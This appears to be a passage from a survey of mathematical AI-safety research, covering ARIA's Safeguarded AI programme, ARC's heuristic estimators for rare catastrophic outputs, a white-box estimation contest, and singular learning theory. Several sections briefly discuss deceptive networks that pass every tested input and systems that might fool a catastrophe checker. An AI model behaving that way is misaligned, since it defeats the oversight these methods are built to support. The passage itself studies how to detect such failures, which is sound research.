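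| **Wider aim** | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | A society more resilient to advanced AI |

ARIA (2025) planned to give the machine-learning money to a single organisation and set a deadline of 1 October for proposals. Dalrymple explained the cancellation of this funding that November, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, such as writing formal proofs. He had also come to think that he would more likely than not reject all the applicants.

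ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems. It had wanted to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, but concluded from progress in AI that high-risk systems would become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These changes make the programme less directly about controlling a powerful AI. Its tools would now mainly check what AI systems produce, such as firewall code, and an untrustworthy AI could still do harm through any channel the tools don't cover.

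### Old results in a new language

One objection is that much of this restates what engineers already knew. Pnueli's method is forty years old. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) used control theory to develop a method for finding suitable assumptions and guarantees for networks of linear systems, including systems that depend on each other in loops. They consider this much harder than using assumptions and guarantees that are already given.

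Capucci and Myers's treatment of differential equations gives the objection some support. It uses Lyapunov functions, which are quantities like energy that are zero at the desired state and shrink over time unless an input pushes the system away. Connecting systems can reduce the guaranteed rate of shrinking, and Capucci and Myers track the reduction with a term they call slack. The slacks add up, and the combined system is stable only if enough of the original rate is left. This way of tracking stability is new, but their worked example, two stable systems in sequence, reproduces a known result of Eduardo Sontag's. They leave practical tools to future work.

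Their defence, and ARIA's, is that a common form saves work. Capucci and Myers can replace one class of systems with another without rebuilding the whole theory. Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious aim to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. The comparison is apt, since Codd's model mattered more for the software people built on it than for any single theorem. But it also means that the categorical languages will have to prove useful in software that people use. So far this work is at step 2 on the scale of uptake. Many university groups are developing the theory, but apparently nobody has documented using a categorical guarantee on a trained network.

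The other objection is that the hard part is building a faithful model of the world, and no theory of composition provides one. Capucci and Myers give a rule for carrying a certificate from a simplified model to a more detailed one, provided that every step of the detailed system matches a step of the simplified one. Showing that a real river or power grid behaves like either model still requires observation, because mathematics can only establish the match between the two models.

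Ammann largely accepts the point. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and for monitoring whether a running system still behaves as its model predicts. Such monitoring can limit the damage from a bad model only if the error shows up in the data while a backup controller still has time to act.

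The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling problem easier, though ARIA's stated reasons for it were urgency and faster feedback. Software is already a formal object, so a proof can be about the program itself instead of an approximation of it. In an earlier American defence programme, verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence for formal verification but little evidence for category theory, which the proof of seL4 did not use.

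## 2022–2026: heuristic arguments about neural networks

A proof certificate settles a question about a system, but nobody knows how to find one for most facts about a large neural network. Number theorists have the same difficulty with prime numbers and often make do with an estimate and a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), but a few lines of arithmetic make it very plausible.

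Roughly one in $\ln N$ of the whole numbers up to $N$ is prime. If $x$ being prime had no bearing on whether $x+2$ is prime, both would be prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. There would then be about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs up to $N$, a number that grows without limit. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) name this assumption in the title of their paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. We treat two events as independent until somebody points out a connection. They took the example from Terence Tao and did not claim the idea as new. They wanted rules for this kind of reasoning as exact as the rules of proof.

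Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. A more serious error comes from overlooking a connection. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, accounting for all the known connections raises the estimate by about 30%.

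### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator would take a formally defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and always return a best guess, $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. A proof checker, by comparison, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement if the proof is invalid. In both cases, someone else has to find the arguments. The estimates would depend on arguments that people can examine, whereas a logical inductor's prices depend on which traders have done well.

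A small circuit in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how an argument changes an estimate. The circuit computes $(x_1 \land x_2) \land (x_2 \land x_3)$ from three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so presuming the brackets are independent gives an estimate of 1/16. An argument that accounts for the shared $x_2$ raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

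Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who all worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear. For example, the estimate of $2X + 3Y$ is twice the estimate of $X$ plus three times the estimate of $Y$.
- Anyone with a proof that $Y \geq 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $Y$ from being negative.
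- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or connects two quantities. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Even linearity is easy to violate. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds, and $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to analyse. Exactly one of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so linearity requires their estimates to add up to 1. The estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2.

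They deliberately did not require every argument to improve the estimate. For twin primes, the first observation is that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is an odd prime. Accounting for this doubles the estimate, moving it from 24% below the value that includes all known connections to about 50% above it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no digits known, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the exact sum. Before any proof is given, the estimator's prediction of its later estimate should also be 90.

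An estimator could satisfy this rule just by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The researchers therefore also tried a version that can be checked from outside, which requires errors to average to zero over a known collection of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this sort for products of correlated Gaussian variables is #P-hard, which makes an efficient algorithm very unlikely.

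### Failures too rare to find by sampling

ARC wants to apply such estimates to the probability that an AI system does something catastrophic. Let $M$ be the system and $C$ a program that inspects its output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The probability is then $\mathbb{E}_x[C(M(x))]$, the average over possible inputs $x$. Testers normally estimate this by trying many inputs, but after $n$ trials they know little about failures much rarer than 1 in $n$.

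Knowing how the system works could make the probability of catastrophe much easier to estimate. Suppose that $C$ returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. An explanation of a real network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate, and developers could then train the system to make the estimate smaller.

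The plan depends on $C$, which a sufficiently capable system might fool. To address this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher could not say how this would work and doubted that any colleague could. Work on the proposal is mostly on hold.

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. Jacob Hilton describes this work in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to cause the rare output, did better still. The team then moved to simpler networks.

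### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. It then chose sampling as the competitor. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single run. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time without relying on samples, provided that it has a suitable explanation of the network. For a network $M$ with parameters $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of about the same size as $\theta$, the requirement is

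$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here $c$ is a randomly chosen part of the input, so there is a different question about the same network for each $c$. Without $c$, $\pi$ could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that untried inputs behave like tried ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs, the structural argument predicts an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator would change the prediction for only those hundred inputs, and so return $100/2^n$, until an argument explains why the others should also give 1.

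A deceptive system could behave well on every input its testers try, so ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour without sampling. It hopes this is possible because it believes striking regularities always have a reason. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%, ARC expects one of two explanations. Either the circuit reuses inputs in a way that can be described in an argument, or its output depends on so few bits that the estimator can check the cases directly. The principle would also imply that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games, about as well as by playing them. Nobody has proved anything so general, and nobody can until "mechanistic" is defined. But for any particular kind of network, researchers can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling using the same amount of compute, which is a much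 clearer test than the six properties offered.

### Random products and random networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives algorithms for estimating the average of a product of many simple random factors. Examples include the probability that a random direction lies on the chosen side of each of $k$ random planes, and the number of ways to satisfy a random list of logical clauses with three variables each. The algorithms multiply in one factor at a time and, after each step, keep only the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. They match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on every problem in the paper except the permanent (the determinant formula without its minus signs) of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

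The main result concerns neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) from its weights. Every layer has the same width $n$, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

For the first layer this is easy. A neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4 receives a Gaussian input with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. Applying $\max(0,x)$ gives an average activation of $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. Later neurons add up activations that are no longer Gaussian and may be correlated, so the algorithm passes cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from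 a Gaussian distribution. Ignoring cumulants above some order $K$ amounts to a broader presumption of independence.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough target errors, the time needed grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used $\max(0,x)$. At width 256, the best versions had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They often take longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

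In 2022, ARC proposed passing cumulants through a computation. Later error analysis showed that cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need corrections. Without these corrections, the error did not shrink as networks got wider.

In the test closest to ARC's purpose, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that a neuron rarely crosses. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples require, their algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million to within 30%. Estimating such probabilities from that many samples is less accurate than always guessing zero. They also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using the algorithm's estimates instead of samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

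### A public contest

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states openly that ARC's methods break down as depth grows. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best one to be mechanistic. The prizes came to more than $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the sizes and budgets:

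| Round | Width | Layers | Arithmetic operations per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

Each budget pays for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311, reports in *predicting a network without running* that sampling did better than formulas in Phase 1. One team calculated that the standard formula method would have come only about fifth even if every approximation in it were exact. Several of the strongest published entries ran the network on 66,048 fixed directions, spread as evenly as possible. One of these, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. The organisers removed two suspiciously good entries from the top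 of the public leaderboard, and as of mid-August nobody had publicly explained the new leading score.

This counts against ARC's expectation for deep, fairly narrow networks, where its theory gave little reason to expect success. jamesrahenry compared the two approaches at other sizes and found that formulas stayed ahead up to about 24 layers at width 64 and beyond 48 layers at width 1,024. Phase 2 should therefore suit formulas better. 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a one-person team using third-order cumulants was around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. AIcrowd moved the deadline from 19 September to 17 October, and ARC had posted no results on its blog by 12 November.

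### From random to trained networks

These results all concern random networks, which have not learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. This is much harder because training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants would miss what the network has learned.

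ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which of these to track. The advice might describe a more structured random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones, and this description would also compress the weights. ARC acknowledges that this does not quite work as stated. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals only its inputs and outputs, so ARC wants to collect the advice during training rather than from the finished network. It would accept an explanation that took as long to find as the network took to train.

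In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. Real inputs are another problem, because nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC would allow sampling for these inputs, on the grounds that the world, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to its testers. ARC's 2026 overview, written by one researcher, says that ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

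The programme is at step 3 on the scale of uptake because of the earlier experiments on small language models. The contest brought in hundreds of outsiders, but they worked on ARC's question and studied untrained networks.

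## 2009–2023: singular learning theory and its route into alignment

ARC tries to use a network's finished weights to estimate how the network will behave. Sumio Watanabe studied an earlier step, learning the weights. Many different weights fit the same data, and his singular learning theory, set out in his 2009 book, describes which of them a Bayesian learner favours and how well they predict new data.

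Neural networks need such an explanation because they can fit almost any training data. A two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and Levine notes that large networks reach zero training error even on random labels. Classical theory predicts performance on new data by counting parameters, so it cannot explain why trained networks usually perform well on new data.

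### Two parameters that count as one

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions, and if a small change of the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a non-zero rate. (The second condition is stated using the Fisher information matrix.) A regular model has a single best setting of its parameters, at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss.

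In a neural network, the best settings usually form whole curves and surfaces. One reason is that the weights on either side of a neuron can be rescaled, a freedom that exists at almost every setting. Other freedoms exist only at certain settings. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that rescaling alone would be a boring technicality. The theory is interesting because different kinds of solution leave different amounts of freedom.

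One can measure this freedom by the volume of parameter settings whose excess loss $K$, the loss above its lowest possible value, is at most $\varepsilon$. With one parameter $w$ between −1 and 1 and $K = w^2$, these settings form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With two parameters in the same range and $K = a^2b^2$, the loss is lowest whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines. The settings within $\varepsilon$ form a thickened cross of area $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon))$. For an ordinary bowl, $K = a^2+b^2$, they form only a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$.

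| Excess loss | Share of settings within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 | Learning coefficient | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

The last two columns come from a general law. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}.$$

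The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. A singular model's $\lambda$ is never larger than that and is often much smaller. The two parameters in $a^2b^2$ count as one by this measure, and the crossing adds the logarithm. When $\lambda$ is small, good settings are plentiful and need little precision. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the parameters.

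### What resolution of singularities does

A network's set of best parameters can have cusps and crossings far more complicated than two lines, and its volume is then hard to calculate directly. Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities. It says that one can always find new coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ in which the function is, near each point, a product of powers. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, states it in the form

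$$K = \alpha(u)\,u_1^{k_1}\cdots u_d^{k_d}, \qquad \text{stretching factor} = |\beta(u)\,u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are never zero. The stretching factor records how the new coordinates enlarge or shrink volumes. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_i+1)/k_i$, and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value at the same point.

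The loss $a^2b^2$ is already a product. Both exponents $k$ are 2 and there is no stretching, so each coordinate gives 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. Substituting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ turns the bowl $a^2+b^2$ into the product $u^2(1+v^2)$, whose second factor is never zero. The substitution stretches areas by $|u|$, so $k = 2$, $h = 1$ and the learning coefficient is $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Both results agree with the table.

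Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a particular model can take years. Murfet recalled that a doctoral student might spend a whole project on the coefficient of one model. Miki Aoyagi has calculated exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which have many layers with no non-linear function between them, and for some networks with one hidden layer. For a broader class of networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani proves only an upper bound, which matches the known values when the network has one input.

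### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian judges a model by the probability it gave to the data before seeing them, averaged over the prior $\varphi$. The free energy of $n$ examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is minus the logarithm of this probability:

$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i \mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A lower free energy is better. Watanabe's central theorem says how it grows with the number of examples:

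$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

- **$nS_n$** is the score that the true distribution itself would get on these examples. No model can beat it on average.
- **$\lambda\log n$** is the cost of not knowing the parameters in advance. Roughly speaking, $n$ examples rule out settings whose excess loss is well above $1/n$. The settings that survive have a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and minus the logarithm of this volume gives both this term and the next.
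- **$-(m-1)\log\log n$** is a small discount for crossings. With a million examples, $\log\log n$ is only about 2.6.
- **$O_p(1)$** is a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. It depends partly on the prior.

In a regular model the second term is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, so every parameter adds the same penalty, whereas the penalty in a singular model depends on the geometry.

The same coefficient determines how well the learner generalises to new data. If the learner averages its predictions over the posterior, its expected excess loss after $n$ examples is $\lambda/n$, apart from terms that shrink faster. With 10,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda = 500$ and an expected excess loss of about 0.05, compared with about 0.005 for a singular model of the same size with $\lambda = 50$.

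In this form, the theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the assumption infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid. It also assumes that $K$ is analytic, meaning it is given by a power series near every point. The common activation function $\max(0,x)$ has a corner at zero, so networks that use it need separate treatment.

### When a better solution overtakes a simpler one

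The formula also applies to a small region around one solution. If the best setting in the region has loss $L$ and the region has learning coefficient $\lambda$, the region's free energy is about $nL + \lambda\log n$. The posterior favours the region where this is lowest. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.51 and a learning coefficient of 2, while a more accurate one has loss 0.50 and a coefficient of 10:

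| Examples | Simple solution | Accurate solution | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 523.8 | 569.1 | Simple |
| 7,100 | 3,638.7 | 3,638.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 5,118.4 | 5,092.1 | Accurate |

Loss is weighted by $n$ but complexity only by $\log n$, so the more accurate solution must eventually become more probable. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 6,500 examples, and about 220 to 1 against it at 7,700. This jump is called a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of a liquid. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior just narrows around one point.

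The example leaves out the lower-order terms. Murfet warned Filan that these terms could in principle prevent such jumps in real systems, and that the constant term was not negligible at the sample sizes his own group used in experiments on a toy network. Researchers can therefore use the theory to decide where to look for phase transitions, but they need experiments to find out how common the transitions are.

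### How the theory reached alignment

For years, almost the only people working on singular learning theory were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. One exception was Shaowei Lin, who wrote his doctoral thesis on it in the United States. AlphaGo and early research on scaling convinced Murfet that deep learning had scientific content, and he looked for a part of it that he could study using his background in geometry. He took up singular learning theory in Melbourne with the statistician Susan Wei.

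Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made the connection with alignment. He was presenting the mathematics by May 2021, in slides called *Singular Information Geometry*, and later emailed Murfet to ask how it might apply to alignment. Murfet missed the first email. When he answered, he said he did not think the theory was useful for alignment.

He changed his mind partly because he came to expect rapid progress in AI. He had seen his work as a contribution to something humanity was building together, and this seemed less worthwhile if machines would soon do the same for a few cents of electricity. He also found an argument for why the theory might matter. Most alignment methods amount to changing the training data, for example by adding examples of good behaviour. If a network learns some patterns in the data more deeply than others, the added ones may be the first to fail when circumstances change.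 By mid-2023 he had sketched a way to study how such patterns arise, using phase transitions to follow a network's development much as biologists learn about an organism by watching it develop.

Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden helped turn this sketch into the developmental interpretability agenda. A two-week summit that began on 19 June 2023 introduced it to the wider alignment community, with tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute in the first week and research talks in the second. Lin (2023), announcing the event in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, called Watanabe's work highly relevant to understanding large networks. When Hoogland first told Filan about the theory at a conference, Filan replied, "Oh yeah, that's nice. Follow your dreams," but he later went to the summit's lectures.

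Hoogland and others founded Timaeus later that year, with a grant of about $142,000 raised through the website Manifund. They wanted to find out whether the important structures in networks form in phase transitions. If so, researchers might be able to detect dangerous capabilities or values as they form and stop them from developing. They also wanted to give mathematicians and physicists a way into alignment through problems close to their own fields. They acknowledged from the start that nobody knew how common such transitions were, and that this was the plan's main weakness. Timaeus has since merged into a larger organisation, Resolution.

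In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) later tied the plan to the worry that networks can give the same outputs on their training data but differ elsewhere, with a deceptive model as the extreme case. Such networks have the same training loss, so telling them apart requires measuring something about their internals.

### An estimator based on shaking the weights

Applying any of this to large networks required a way to measure $\lambda$. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the coefficient for the neighbourhood of a single trained network $w^*$, and showed how to estimate it.

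Applying the free-energy formula directly would mean calculating the free energy of the neighbourhood, subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$, where $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ training examples, and dividing by $\log n$. The free energy is an integral that nobody can calculate for a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues replaced it in three steps.

1. **Replace the boundary with a pull.** Keeping a sampler inside a small ball is awkward. They let it go anywhere, but add a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ that pulls it back towards the trained network.
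2. **Replace the integral with an average.** In 2013 Watanabe had shown that one can estimate the free energy from the average loss under a flattened posterior, in which the data count only $\beta = 1/\log n$ times as much as usual. The estimate of the LLC then becomes
$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$
3. **Sample cheaply.** They draw the values of $w$ by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step of size $s$ uses the loss on a small batch of examples:
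$$\Delta w = -\tfrac{s}{2}\big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\big) + \sqrt{s}\,\xi,$$
where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise.

In effect, the method randomly perturbs the weights and records how much the loss rises. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. For $L_n = w^2$, if the pull is weak enough to ignore, the sampled $w$ is Gaussian with variance $1/(2n\beta)$, so the average of $n\beta w^2$ is 1/2, which is the correct value.

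Murfet had been very pessimistic about the method because he did not believe anyone would ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately, and SGLD is a crude sampler. But the LLC may depend on features of the posterior that even crude samples capture. Lau and colleagues tested this on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's theorem gives the true value, and the estimates were close to it. For ordinary networks, no true value is known to compare with. The theory also does not determine $s$ and $\gamma$, so users of the estimator have to choose them. Murfet trusted changes in an estimate during training more than its absolute value.

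### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, attended the June workshop and left unconvinced. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published that November, Skalse (2023) denied that the theory offers any explanation of why neural networks generalise. Skalse's example was a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree four. The model has more parameters than it needs and an analytic loss, so Watanabe's theorems apply, but this alone doesn't make it good at predicting anything in particular.

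A smaller example shows how $\lambda$ depends on the way a model is parameterised. Suppose a model fits a line through the origin, and the true slope is zero. If the slope is a parameter $w$, the excess loss is proportional to $w^2$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the slope is $w^3$, the model can represent exactly the same lines, but the excess loss is proportional to $w^6$ and $\lambda$ is only 1/6. If the slope is $w^3+1$, the lower $\lambda$ occurs when the true slope is 1 instead. The theory correctly predicts how each version learns, but it takes the mapping from parameters to functions as given, and that mapping determines which functions count as simple. Explaining why networks do well on real data also requires showing that their architecture favours the functions that occur in the world.

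Skalse preferred to discuss simplicity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Some commenters thought this was a mistake. One saw no strong link between Kolmogorov complexity and generalisation in the usual sense of low error on new data. Another pointed out that many parameter settings give each of the functions in the polynomial example, so one has to calculate which has the lower learning coefficient. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré largely accepted that there was a gap between what people want explained and what the theory currently explains. He thought Skalse's alternative could itself count as part of a theory of singular models, and that one could study how it relates to the learning coefficient.

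Murfet agrees that the learning coefficient differs from program length. With his student Will Troiani, he studied a learner whose hypotheses are programs, and found that it also favours programs that still work when some steps go wrong. When Filan raised Skalse's question with him in 2024, Murfet suggested a more modest use for the theory. If a network could solve a task in two ways, one could estimate the LLC of each solution, predict which one the posterior gives more weight, and check whether training produces that solution.

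Skalse is right that the $\lambda/n$ formula does not explain why networks generalise. It changes the question to why their learning coefficients are low on real data, which is still some progress because researchers can investigate that with the estimator. The theory also leaves a gap for safety, since Watanabe's result is about new data of the same kind as the training data. As Levine notes, nothing in the theory guarantees that the favoured solution does what its designers intended rather than taking a shortcut that works in training.

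A later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorems but questions whether the limit they describe applies to real networks at realistic sample sizes. With very many parameters, the approximation errors can be enormous. The theorems also require exact singularities. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ has a learning coefficient of 1/2, but until there are tens of millions of examples, the second term is negligible and the model learns almost as if its loss were $w^4$, which has a coefficient of 1/4.

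### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems are about the posterior, which gradient descent does not compute. Training also often reuses each example many times. A Bayesian phase transition happens at a certain number of examples and a jump during training at a certain step, and no theorem shows that one implies the other.

Training on small random batches makes each step noisy, and under some conditions this noisy training can approximate sampling from a flattened posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard conditions. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the pattern of the noise must change slowly as the weights move. Even then, the result describes the distribution that training would reach if it ran for long enough, so it does not show where a particular run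 will stop.

The most direct theoretical evidence comes from Larsson (2026). *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies gradient descent with equally strong noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. The weights stay on the set where the loss is zero but can move along it. The analysis suggests that they drift towards more singular points, and that the pull becomes overwhelming near those points. With the loss $a^2b^2$, weights that start on either of the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$ move to the point where the lines cross and stop there. With $a^2b^4$, weights that start on the line $a=0$, which has a learning coefficient of 1/2, reach the line $b=0$, which has a coefficient of 1/4, and never leave it.

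This is the preference that Watanabe found in Bayesian learners, but here it comes from the dynamics of training. Larsson acknowledges that he identifies the likely limiting behaviour without proving that training converges to it. He also assumes an analytic loss and uniform noise, while the noise in real training is stronger in some directions than others. His result is about the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's depends on the loss averaged over all possible data.

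The LLC's definition is also a problem, because it applies at a minimum, while training often slows down near saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. At a saddle, the volume of settings whose loss is at most slightly higher does not shrink to zero as the allowed increase does. Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where one can calculate the course of training exactly. The open problem is to find the right version of the coefficient at each saddle, then prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the connection between the theory and the stages of ordinary training conjectural.

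Experimenters have mostly worked around the gap. Hoogland describes the Bayesian learner as an idealisation whose predictions they test on networks trained in the usual way. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each saved copy of a network as a small Bayesian model, without assuming that training as a whole is Bayesian. Murfet points out that an LLC estimate is meaningful regardless, since it describes how the loss responds when the weights are disturbed. Such estimates are enough to compare two networks, or the same network at two points in training, but predicting which solution training will reach requires closing the gap.

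## 2023–2026: experiments with singular learning theory

Since 2023, researchers have studied what LLC estimates reveal about what a network has learned. They first checked whether the LLC changes when a network learns something new. Later, they tried to identify which part of the network was responsible, and then to choose training data that would make the network learn something else.

### Early experiments on small networks

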